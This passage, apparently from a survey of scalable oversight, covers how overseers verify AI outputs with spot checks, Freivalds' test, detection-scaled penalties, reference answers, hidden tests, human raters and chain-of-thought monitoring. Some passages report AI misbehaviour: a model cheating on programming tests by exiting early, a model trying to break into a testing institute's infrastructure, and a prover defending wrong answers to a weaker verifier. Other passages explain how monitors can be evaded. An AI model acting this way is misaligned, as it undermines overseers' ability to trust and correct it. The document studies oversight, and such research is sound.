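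Li and colleagues also analyse a generator that has a perfect proof checker and is given the existing literature, which contains a share $\alpha$ of all valuable mathematics. In the hardest cases they construct, the generator can cover at most $\alpha/2$ of the valuable statements if it produces only finitely many worthless ones. If it may keep producing worthless statements forever, however rarely, it can reach $1-\alpha/2$. With $\alpha = 0.4$, those limits are 20% and 80%. The checker excludes false statements, but somebody still has to find the valuable statements among those that pass.

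People can often recognise great writing that they could never produce. Davidson and colleagues call this an aesthetic gap, and add that such work is difficult to measure objectively. Without ground truth, nobody can calculate accuracy before or after filtering, so it is hard to know how far to trust a judge's taste.

### Facts the verifier never learned

A verifier with no information about a basketball game can't work out the score by thinking harder. To see how models come to recognise facts, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, including one that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained eight open models on ten rewordings of each fact. As training went on, they asked the models to name the cure and to judge correct and incorrect statements about it.

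At first the models could neither judge the statements nor name the cure. They learned to judge the statements first, and with more training most became reliable at both, which closed the gap. Further training on unrelated facts reopened it, because their ability to name the cure collapsed while their ability to recognise it declined more slowly.

The same three stages appeared in commercial models tested on events from 2002 to 2024. The models became reliable at both tasks earliest for stock prices, which many sources report, later for basketball scores, and never fully for lottery numbers. For basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Suppose Alice and Bob remember different scores and Alice is right. If the model judges each score separately and its errors are independent, it accepts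 only Alice's score about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only Bob's about 2% of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or neither.

These error rates, like any judge's, depend on the answers in the test. Davidson and colleagues point out that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London", and an overseer of a capable system will mostly face plausible errors like "London".

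Models can also fail to reject out-of-date facts. When the researchers changed an invented fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. Nothing in the training text had ruled out the old one. Commercial models showed a milder form of this with weekly music charts. They were less likely to reject a song that had held the same position in a neighbouring week than a random song from the top ten. Longer reasoning did not make the verdicts more accurate overall, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements.

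In 2023, West, Lu and colleagues proposed almost the opposite pattern, the "generative AI paradox", in which models could produce expert-looking work without a matching ability to understand such work. Their idea was about an earlier generation of models and covered more than facts. Recognition came first in the experiments with invented facts, but that doesn't carry over to every task.

Chandak and colleagues found that models checked answers to exam questions about as well as they produced them, and that the smaller models were worse at checking. The models judged each multiple-choice option separately and passed a question only if they accepted the right option and rejected all the others. This is a strict standard, especially on MMLU-Pro, one of the tests, which has ten options per question. A model that judged each option correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would pass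 only about 60% of those questions.

### Checking one's own answers and checking a stronger model's

A model may be better at checking answers than at producing them and still be unable to check a stronger model. Suppose a small model can recognise many basketball scores that it can't recall, so it can improve its own answers by filtering them. A larger model might get all those scores right and make mistakes only about games missing from the small model's training data. The small model would accept correct and wrong scores for those games equally often, so its verdicts on them would be useless.

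A weak model can also check a stronger one without being good at the task, if it has the correct answers. Chandak and colleagues gave a model with 1.7 billion parameters the correct answers to hard mathematics questions and had it grade the answers of a model with 7 billion. Its grades agreed with the ground truth at 0.97, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored only 0.72 when it graded without the correct answers. On questions from other subjects, more than 80% of the errors that large models made when grading without the correct answers came from accepting wrong answers. The small grader only had to judge whether two answers were equivalent, but questions that nobody has solved have no answer key.

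Without outside help, smaller models look less promising as checkers. Davidson and colleagues found that when developers distil a large model by training a smaller one to imitate it, the smaller one keeps more of the ability to accept correct statements than of the ability to reject wrong ones. Such a checker would have a high false acceptance rate. Using another company's model helps less than one might hope. GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each got more than 90% of stock prices right, but they failed on the same prices more than twice as often as chance would predict.

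Checking a Hamiltonian cycle or a Lean proof avoids this problem, because the test is the same no matter who produced the answer. A stronger system may find a trip that the clerk would never have found, but she still only has to look up 20 roads. When a verifier has to rely on its own knowledge or judgment, its record of checking its own answers is a poor guide to how well it will check a stronger model's, so experimenters have to measure its error rates on the stronger model's answers.

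## How much can an overseer learn from checking a few randomly chosen parts?

A clerk can look up all 20 roads in a proposed round trip, but many answers are too long to check in full. An overseer who checks only a few random parts may learn almost as much as one who checks everything, or very little, depending mostly on how many of the possible checks a wrong answer would fail.

The most favourable cases come from interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover about a claim. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover, however capable, may convince it of a false one except with some small probability. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, compare the prover to an AI model and the verifier to the person overseeing it.

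Suppose Bob is colour-blind, and Alice tells him that two balls that look identical to him are different colours. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out and asks Alice whether he did. If the colours differ, she can answer correctly every time. If the balls are identical, she can only guess, and her chance of being right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. Bob can therefore become almost certain of something he can't see, because he knows whether he swapped the balls and Alice doesn't. If he swapped them every second time instead of tossing a coin, she could learn the pattern and pass the test with two identical balls.

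### Testing a matrix product

The same idea works for a long calculation. Suppose an AI system multiplies two matrices, $A$ and $B$, each a grid of numbers with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and reports the product as $C$. The ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. In 1977, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much faster test. The overseer picks a column $t$ of 1,000 random zeros and ones, then compares $A(Bt)$ with $Ct$. This takes at most three million multiplications. A correct product always passes, and a wrong one passes at most half the time.

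A small case shows why. Let

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix},$$

and suppose the system reports 51 in place of 50. There are four possible columns $t$. With (0, 0) and (1, 0), the second column of $C$ plays no part, so the error goes unnoticed. With (0, 1), the overseer gets (22, 50) from $A(Bt)$ and (22, 51) from $Ct$. With (1, 1), she gets (41, 93) and (41, 94). Two of the four choices expose the error.

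The same argument works for matrices of any size. Let $D = AB - C$, and suppose the entry of $D$ in row $j$ and column $k$ is not zero. Once every entry of $t$ except the $k$-th is fixed, changing the $k$-th entry from 0 to 1 changes the $j$-th entry of $Dt$, so at most one of the two values can make it zero. At least half of all possible columns $t$ therefore expose the error. Ten independent checks miss it with probability at most 1 in 1,024, and for 1,000-by-1,000 matrices they take 30 million multiplications instead of a billion.

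The system must commit to $C$ before the overseer draws $t$. In the small example, if the system had access to her choice of (1, 0) beforehand, it could write anything in the second column.

Recomputing randomly chosen entries of $C$ would be a much weaker test. Each entry takes 1,000 multiplications, so with the multiplications needed for one Freivalds check, the overseer could recompute 3,000 of the million entries. If just one entry is wrong, she would find it 0.3% of the time. Freivalds' test is stronger because each check combines entries from the whole matrix, and at least half of the possible checks would detect a single wrong entry.

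### One conflict in a schedule

Zhang and colleagues use a conference schedule as their main example. A language model proposes the schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser turns this claim into a list of requirements, such as that a speaker is available at the time of a session or that two sessions in the same room don't overlap. Suppose there are 50 requirements and the schedule violates one of them. If she draws a requirement at random, she has a 1 in 50 chance of finding the conflict. Fifty draws, with repeats allowed, miss it with probability

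$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{50}\right)^{50} \approx 0.36.$$

She needs 149 draws to bring that down to 5%, which is about three times the work of reading the whole list. If she avoids repeats, she still has to read 48 of the 50 requirements.

Fourteen draws would be enough if the schedule violated ten requirements, or if it violated a fifth of the requirements on a list of 50,000. Spot checks work well only when a false claim must fail in many places. The model can get a schedule with a single conflict past the organiser without predicting her draws, because there is so little for her to find.

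Chen and colleagues formalize this. They consider a computation that relies on many separate judgments, such as a person's opinion of each passage in a document. The computation is robust if its final result stays the same when a small share $\varepsilon$ of those judgments is wrong. One of their protocols needs about $2/\varepsilon$ random checks. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, that is 200 checks, whether there are 10,000 judgments or a million. If more than 1% of the judgments are wrong, 200 checks miss all of the wrong ones at most 13% of the time, and 400 checks miss them all less than 2% of the time. The model first has to send a cryptographic fingerprint of all its answers, so that it can't change them once the verifier's choice of checks is revealed.

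The robustness condition is so demanding that Chen and colleagues' opening example, a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct, fails it, because one bad clause can change the verdict. They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional human mistakes, but it would not make the verdict on the contract robust. If three people judge each of 500 passages, a model needs to misreport only two of the 1,500 judgments to hide a bad clause.

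Their other protocol spreads errors out, as Freivalds' test does. It requires the judgments to follow a polynomial of low degree. Two different polynomials of degree 100 or less agree at no more than 100 points, so checking one random point out of a million tells them apart at least 99.99% of the time. Data in a database can be put in this form, but human judgment doesn't obviously follow a polynomial. Both protocols also need a description of the computation, and Chen and colleagues leave open how to handle tasks that nobody knows how to describe.

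### A review that allows for human mistakes

Freivalds' test assumes that the overseer does the arithmetic correctly. Zhang and colleagues designed a review for people who make mistakes. In each round, the person chooses a check on one fixed claim, the model supplies the records or calculations needed, and she carries out the check. She accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it if any check fails or she runs out of rounds first.

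Let $q$ be an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a correctly executed check, and let $c$ be a lower limit on the chance that she executes it correctly. In the worst case, every check she gets wrong lets the claim through, so a false claim passes with probability at most

$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q).$$

The overseer keeps a running value $M$, which starts at 1, and divides it by $\bar q$ after each pass. She accepts when $M$ reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the risk of false acceptance she will tolerate. For a 5% risk, $M$ must reach 20. If she makes no mistakes, $M$ doubles with each passed Freivalds check and reaches 32 after five. If she carries out only 90% of the checks correctly, $\bar q$ is 0.55 and five passes bring $M$ to 19.9, so she needs a sixth.

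Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most $\delta$, whatever strategy the model uses. The reasoning resembles the proof that no betting system beats a fair casino. With perfect Freivalds checks, $M$ doubles at most half of the time for a false claim and otherwise drops to zero, so its average never rises above 1. $M$ can therefore reach 20 at most one time in 20, because otherwise its average would exceed 1. The model cannot raise the average above 1 by adapting its answers to the reviewer's earlier questions.

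The reviewer can also follow up on anything suspicious. If the schedule has Lee giving a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and joining a panel at 10:15, the organiser will naturally ask about that first. The guarantee still holds as long as each round has a fixed chance of being a random draw from the full list, but the questions she picks herself don't strengthen it. Zhang and colleagues work through an example with ten sessions, 100 requirements and an organiser who has time for 20 checks. If she carries out 90% of checks correctly, she needs 332 passes to reach a 5% risk when every check is drawn at random, and 1,663 when only a fifth are.

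More checks would not fix this review, because false rejections would also add up. A schedule without conflicts is guaranteed to pass 332 checks only with probability $0.9^{332}$, which is effectively zero. The tolerable rate of false acceptance sets a minimum number of checks, and the tolerable rate of false rejection sets a maximum. For this schedule, the minimum is far above the maximum.

Zhang and colleagues consider a reviewer who has a fixed amount of effort to check the product of two 20 × 20 matrices. Their targets are at most 5% false acceptance and 10% false rejection. They assume that she would multiply the matrices correctly 93.8% of the time, so a wrong product might get past her 6.2% of the time. If she divides the same effort among five Freivalds checks, she meets both targets, accepting a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91.1% of the time.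 Four checks would let through too many wrong products, and six would reject too many correct ones. The advantage over direct multiplication depends on their guesses about how hard the arithmetic is for a person. If direct multiplication were half as demanding as they assume, it would meet both targets too.

Nobody has measured $c$ for human reviewers in this protocol. It has to hold for every answer the model might give, including accurate answers laid out confusingly, so an average success rate is not enough. The guarantee also covers only one claim at a time. If the model can submit a new wrong schedule after each rejection, and each has an independent 5% chance of being accepted, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be accepted within 20 attempts.

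### When a model chooses the checks

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which a second language model plays the reviewer, using a procedure from *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026). The first model, the prover, answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five smaller claims. The second, the verifier, can accept the answer, reject it or challenge the claim that looks weakest, and the prover may change its answer in response. The table gives the shares of wrong and correct first answers that the verifier accepted without a change. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level science questions. The runs on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test of expert knowledge, used 513 questions.

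| Test | Prover / verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.9% | 66.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 4.4% | 54.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 | 57.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 25.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.9% | 73.5% |

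On the science questions, the Claude and GPT verifiers were fairly good at separating correct answers from wrong ones. The Gemini prover made too few mistakes to show whether its verifier could do the same. On the harder test, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones, so its approval was no sign that an answer was correct. The GPT-5.5 and Gemini pair did better, but 110 of the 268 answers that its verifier accepted unchanged were wrong.

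In a separate test, the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to each of the 198 science questions. Haiku accepted 12 of these answers (6.1%). When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that its defence should be convincing, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%), a difference that could easily be chance. Both rates are lower than the 14.9% for Sonnet's honest mistakes. This may be because Sonnet's honest mistakes occur mostly on questions that are hard for Haiku too, whereas the deliberate ones covered every question.

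The proof about false acceptance doesn't apply to any of these runs, because Haiku picks its challenges by judgment, not by a random draw with a known chance of finding an error, and may accept an answer without challenging anything. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that the verifier fails on the harder test because it lacks the knowledge to challenge the answers effectively. In a debate, an opposing model chooses which step to attack, so the judge doesn't have to find it alone.

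### Penalties scaled to the chance of detection

A check that rarely finds anything can still discourage a system from cheating if the penalty is large enough. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 changes a week to a company's software, and engineers examine a random 200 of them closely. If they recognise a forbidden shortcut whenever they examine one, the system has a 2% chance of getting caught. Let the shortcut earn a reward of 1 if nobody notices and a penalty of $F$ if somebody does. Its expected reward is

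$$0.98 \times 1 - 0.02F,$$

which is negative only if $F$ is more than 49. In general, for a gain $g$ and a chance of detection $p$, the penalty must exceed $g(1-p)/p$.

Jeremy Bentham argued in 1789 that a punishment must be more severe when it is less certain. Saunders applies this to an agent that might copy from a large library. The overseer compares the agent's work with a few randomly chosen books and detects the copying if the source is among them. The overseer doesn't need to know which book to look for, as long as that book might be chosen.

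The scheme assumes that the agent knows which actions are forbidden and correctly weighs a rare penalty against a frequent gain. An agent that learns by trial and error may not do either. If it tries the shortcut 20 times, it has a 67% chance of never being penalised, in which case training will have rewarded the shortcut 20 times. The overseer also needs a good estimate of the chance of detection. If the engineers recognise only half of the shortcuts they examine, the chance of detection is 1%, and with a penalty of 49 the shortcut still has an expected reward of 0.50. Saunders proposes using a low estimate of $p$, which makes the penalty larger than necessary.

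Larger penalties make false alarms worse, though. If the engineers wrongly condemn one in ten of the honest changes they examine, the expected penalty is about 0.1 for every honest change the system makes, so it would do better to avoid any change worth less than that. Saunders describes a similar problem with an agent that has to choose between writing about Shakespeare and an obscure blog post. It picks the blog post, even if an essay on Shakespeare would be more valuable, because so many people have written about Shakespeare that it might repeat one of them by accident. The agent would also tend to prefer work in which any offence would be hard to detect.

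### Which answers deserve an expensive check?

The engineers could choose their 200 changes better if a quick check, such as a small model, first scored all 10,000. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) analyse a rule with two thresholds. The system rejects answers that score below the lower threshold, accepts those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a slower checker. They prove that a rule of this form is optimal when the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 70% of answers with a score of 0.7 are correct.

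Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to a close examination, 10 to accepting a wrong answer and 4 to rejecting a correct one. For an answer with calibrated score $w$, the expected loss is $10(1-w)$ from accepting it and $4w$ from rejecting it. The engineers therefore minimize expected loss by accepting answers that score above 0.9, rejecting those below 0.25 and examining the rest. Calibration alone doesn't make the scores useful. If 70% of all answers are correct, a checker that gives every answer 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but the engineers would have to examine every answer.

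In practice the weaker checker's scores may be badly calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues adjust the thresholds as results come in. If the stronger checker saw only doubtful answers, mistakes among the confident ones would go unnoticed. Their algorithm also sends it a small random share of the confident answers, and gives those results more weight to account for the ones it skipped. Over a long run, this keeps false acceptances and false rejections close to chosen targets, even if the questions change or the scores are poor.

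Random checks work much better here than they did for the schedule, because the aim is to estimate how often errors occur. If 5% of the 10,000 software changes contained a fault the engineers could recognise, a random sample of 200 would almost certainly include at least one of them. But a sample that size would miss a single sabotaged change 98% of the time.

Kiyani and colleagues tested the two-threshold method on small sudokus, which a model filled in one digit at a time. With a thorough check of every digit, the model solved 44.2% of the puzzles and needed 5.32 thorough checks per puzzle. With the two-threshold method and error targets of 1%, it solved 43.1% and needed 2.87. With the quick check alone, it solved 33.6%. Savings were smaller on the hardest problems from MATH, a standard mathematics test, where the quick check's scores were less decisive. There the model reached 60% accuracy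 with 2 thorough checks per problem under the two-threshold method, compared with 63.5% accuracy and 2.8 checks when thorough checks were used throughout.

The error targets are averages over all answers, so an overseer can meet them even if the weak check is confidently wrong on a rare kind of question. Kiyani and colleagues suggest letting the thresholds depend on the question and the answer, but leave this for later work.

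### Oversight per hour of human time

Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that the central problem is how to ration human effort. Shlegeris is more concerned with systems that take a great many actions, any one of which a person could assess with enough time, than with actions that no human could understand, which people often imagine when they discuss scalable oversight. An oversight method is valuable if it gives better judgments for the same amount of human work, or equally good ones for less.

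If the software company has 20 engineers who each work 40 hours a week, they can spend just under five minutes on each of the 10,000 changes or four hours on each of 200. Five minutes might be enough to spot a missing test, but a well-hidden security hole could take hours to find. Shlegeris expects much of the risk from AI to come from early systems that aren't much smarter than people. A developer could probably recognise a dangerous action by such a system if it spent the project's whole budget checking that action, but it has to divide the budget among all the system's actions, and each share may be too small.

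For training, the right balance between the number of judgments and the effort put into each depends on how many judgments a model needs. If more capable models learn from fewer examples, developers might do best to collect far fewer judgments and put much more effort into each. Shlegeris also distinguishes producing too few judgments from producing them too late. Four hours of review may be practical for a single risky action, but the agent has to wait for the verdict, and slow feedback also makes some kinds of training less effective.

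One reader asked what it would mean to understand a single action, such as a left turn in a maze, apart from the plan it belongs to. The discussion settled on a modest standard, that the overseer must know how good the answer is but need not know the best one. For the maze, the overseer probably only needs to see where the path ends and how long it is.

Shlegeris accepts that some actions could be too subtle for an overseer to judge, however many resources it has. The one-way function puzzle is an example when the overseer lacks the input.

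## What can an overseer know that the system does not?

In the one-way function puzzle, the decisive information had to come from the agent. Overseers can also get such information from an answer key, a test the system has not seen, or their own circumstances. Sometimes they can also read how the system reached its answer.

### Reference answers

A judge with a reference answer only has to decide whether two answers agree. Without one, the judge has to work out the answer first, so *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models this kind of judging as solving the question again. Suppose a judge answers a share $c$ of four-option questions correctly, and its mistakes are independent of the system's and spread evenly over the wrong options. It accepts a correct answer with probability $c$ and a wrong one with probability $(1-c)/3$. With $c = 0.7$, it accepts 70% of correct answers and 10% of wrong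 ones. A judge that guesses has $c = 0.25$ and accepts 25% of both. But if the judge always made the same mistakes as the system, it would accept every wrong answer.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured how much a reference answer helps a judge model. Six models answered 200 questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance, and analysts marked the answers. Judge models then had to pick the correct answer from pairs in which one was correct and one was incorrect. The table shows how closely OpenAI's GPT-4o, as a judge, agreed with the analysts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

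| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions it could answer | Questions it could not answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Its own answer | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| A human-written answer | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The fall from 0.28 to 0.14 is within the margin of error, but the rise to 0.80 is far outside it. With a human-written reference, GPT-4o judged answers to questions it couldn't answer almost as well as answers to those it could. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) also found that using the judge's own answer as a reference improves its judgments when that answer is right and worsens them when it is wrong.

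A reference can partly make up for a judge's weaker general ability. When judges marked one answer at a time, the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.63 with human-written references, while GPT-4o scored 0.52 with references it wrote itself. GPT-4o did better than Qwen when they chose between two answers, scoring 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56.

All this depends on the reference being right. Krumdick and colleagues took some of their questions from MT-Bench, a test that came with model-written references, and found 15 of the 40 references wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it was 3. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, agreement with the analysts fell from 0.46 without a reference to 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), models given a false solution gave some correct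 student answers close to zero marks. They still ranked the answers in roughly the right order, so the damage would be smaller for an overseer who needs only a ranking.

A judge may also ignore a good reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judge models often do this when the reference conflicts with what they learned in training. Krumdick and colleagues saw a few judges overrule a reference that was wrong, so this isn't always harmful. But a judge that overrules its references is relying on its own ability again, which the references were meant to prevent.

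Good references take a lot of human work. Each of the finance questions took about an hour to create, including its answer. People can save some work by checking model-written answers instead of writing their own, since GPT-4o references that people had verified did about as well as human-written ones. An unaided judge can also reduce the human work, but only up to a limit. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, a 2025 conference paper, considers methods that use a few correct labels to remove the bias from a large number of model verdicts. It proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation, no such method can cut the number of correct labels needed by more than half.

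When a task has many acceptable answers, a single reference can mislead, because a judge can easily mistake a difference from it for an error. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that a correct reference summary did not help a judge find errors in news summaries. Giving the judge the original article raised its precision, but adding the reference summary removed 82% of that gain.

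The article itself was much more useful, as source documents were in general. In one example, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replies that the passages it retrieved don't include the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also had the passages, it pointed out that one of them included a price per square foot. Kumar and colleagues ran a larger test with three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more. They scored each judge by averaging the share of faulty claims it flagged and the share of sound claims it left alone, so random guessing would score 0.5 on average. The worst judge with the sources scored 0.775, higher than the best judge without them, which scored 0.587.

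The assistant had the same passages, so they gave the judge no private information. They only let it check whether the answer respected them. A judge that lacks such material can make a system's answers worse if the system acts on its advice. In a test of instruction following, a model's answers met 84% of the requirements at first, but only 70% after the model revised them on the advice of a judge that had not seen the task. When the model was simply told to revise, its answers met 87%.

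### Hidden tests and later outcomes

An overseer can run a program on tests that the system has not seen, and doesn't need to understand the code to read the results. Suppose the small firm wants a program that works out invoice totals, and the clerk has 50 old invoices with known totals. If the system has seen those invoices, it can write a program that looks up the 50 totals instead of calculating them. Otherwise, the easiest way to pass is usually to do the calculation properly.

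Tests like these detect only violations of the requirements they cover. Suppose the firm has ten requirements, the tests cover seven, and 400 of 1,000 candidate programs each break exactly one requirement, chosen at random. The tests catch about 280 of the faulty programs. The other 120 pass along with the 600 good ones, so one accepted program in six is faulty. Every remaining fault breaks an untested requirement, such as handling refunds correctly, so another thousand tests of the seven covered requirements would not find any of them. A system trained to pass the tests would also get no reward for handling refunds correctly.

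Tests may be too few even for the requirements they are meant to cover. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) expanded the tests for a standard set of programming problems by a factor of about 80. The new tests caught a lot of wrong code that had passed the original ones.

Hidden tests must also be out of the system's reach. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) once gave a model a cybersecurity task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing infrastructure. This set off a security alert, and no information leaked. If the model had succeeded on a test with a hidden answer, the institute could have lost its knowledge advantage without anyone noticing.

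An overseer can check forecasts by waiting for the outcome. Suppose two systems predict which of the firm's 100 customers will pay within 30 days, and 80 of them do. The first system gives every customer an 80% chance. The second gives 95% to 80 customers, of whom 76 pay, and 20% to the other 20, of whom 4 pay. Forecasts are commonly scored with the Brier score, the average of $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. The first system scores 0.16, and the second, which distinguishes between customers, scores 0.07. The clerk can calculate both scores from the next bank statement, although she could not have made either forecast.

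She has to wait a month for the outcome, and a forecast about pensions might take decades to score. One outcome is also weak evidence of the forecast's accuracy, since a customer with a 20% chance of paying will sometimes pay. And if the firm refuses credit to the 20 doubtful customers, it will never learn whether they would have paid. Researchers can avoid the wait by asking about past events, but then the outcome may be in the system's training data.

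### What the user knows

The clerk could not say over how many years the firm should spread the cost of its van. But if the system chose eight years and she knows the owner plans to sell the van next spring, she can tell the schedule is wrong without learning more accounting. Users often have this kind of knowledge of their own plans, local facts and requirements they never thought to write down.

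Several studies find that professionals use information an algorithm lacks. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues) found that radiologists made better diagnoses when they had contextual information about the case, whereas AI predictions did not help consistently. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on child protection, outcomes improved after workers got access to an algorithm's risk scores, even though the workers did not direct more investigations at children with higher scores. They used other information to make better choices.

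*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) tests for this kind of knowledge in college advising by comparing students who look identical in the algorithm's data. If the students an adviser chooses to help go on to have systematically different grades from the others, the adviser's choice may reflect something the data left out. The study found evidence that advisers did use such information.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can improve on a more accurate AI system. People and the system both checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The system, which could search the web, was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority verdict of the human raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the system was least confident, people got 71.3% right and the system only 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy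 to 89.3%.

The raters had no private facts about the sentences and, like the AI system, could search the web. They helped because they made different mistakes from the system, and a confidence score showed where the system was weak. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the raters also saw the quotations and search results the system had found, but not its verdict. When they saw its verdict and reasoning as well, they did worse on the sentences it had got wrong. In a later round with more practised raters, the quotations no longer helped.

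In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in eight sets of questions, including ones about whether a model was lying and whether an agent's plan was safe. Groups of three raters got 62.5% right and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet got 65.3%. The raters were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always knew which answer to trust would have scored 78.0%. No automatic method for choosing between the answers came close to that score. Across 260 combinations of data and confidence measures, the best method for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had found a gain of only 0.4 points, partly because their model's confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong.

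Human judgments were less useful when raters had help from the model. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unassisted raters were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, while raters who first saw three candidate answers from Sonnet were right on 20.6% of them. The groups were not randomly assigned, so other differences may explain part of the drop, but Jain and colleagues found something similar when raters saw the AI's verdict. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when the AI seemed confident.

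People can also overrule a model that is right. In the lie-detection experiment reported in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants saw the predictions of a model that was 90% accurate, but they were right only 76% of the time. Human review made the result worse because people are poor at detecting lies and had little to add to the model's predictions.

Even correct private knowledge can be worthless if it doesn't change the decision. Suppose the firm earns £1,000 if it ships goods on credit and the customer pays, and loses £4,000 if the customer doesn't. Shipping is worthwhile if the chance of payment is above 80%. The system estimates it at 95%. The clerk has heard that the customer lost a large contract, which lowers the chance to 85%. Her information triples the risk of non-payment, but the firm should still ship. But if the firm would lose £9,000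 from non-payment, it should ship only when the chance of payment is above 90%. Shipping at 85% would lose £500 on average, so her information is worth £500 because it stops the shipment.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, call this quantity boundary regret. If $a_x$ is the action that looks best on the model's evidence $x$, $h$ is what the human adds and $r_a$ is the reward from action $a$, it is

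$$\max_a E[r_a \mid x,h] - E[r_{a_x} \mid x,h].$$

The human's information has no value for the decision unless it makes some other action better. Shah and colleagues estimated this value for five radiologists and a model that read 500 chest X-rays. When both kinds of error were equally bad, the cases where a radiologist's reading most improved the model's prediction also tended to be those where it was most valuable for the decision. They then changed the rewards so that treatment was worthwhile only if the chance of disease was above five in six. Under these rewards, the radiologist's reading had no estimated value for the decision in 97.4% of the tenth of cases where radiologist and model disagreed most. An overseer with little time should therefore look for cases where her information could change the decision, not just those where she knows something extra.

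### The system's reasoning and activations

The overseer can also learn how the system reached its answer. Many current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. An editor who reads it might find the name of the novel that a story came from, and would then have only two books to compare. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should look for signs of intended misbehaviour in this text. They add that such monitoring will miss some misbehaviour and that the opportunity to do it may be easily lost.

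Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger reasoning model on programming tasks. The stronger model sometimes cheated, for example by making a program exit before its tests could fail. GPT-4o was far better at detecting this when it could read the model's reasoning than when it had only the model's actions and outputs. Recognising a written plan to skip the tests can take much less skill than recognising the shortcut in code.

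The overseer loses this advantage if the decisive step isn't in the text, either because the model left it out or because it didn't need to write it down. In the UK AISI report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

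A model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it works, might contain information missing from its written reasoning. Researchers train a probe, a small program, to predict something about the answer from those numbers. Shi and colleagues trained probes on a 9-billion-parameter model to predict whether its answers were correct, so that people could take over where it was likely to be wrong. The probes helped on some sets of questions but not others, and no method that used the model's internals, including the probes, consistently beat whichever of the human or the model did better alone. An outside overseer usually can't read a model's activations, though its developer can.

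### Information the system cannot infer

A system may still be able to work out a fact that has been kept out of its input. Chandak and colleagues trained a model to pick answers without seeing the questions. It was right 93% of the time on GoldenSwag because the wording of the options revealed the right answers, even though the test's designers had tried to remove such shortcuts.

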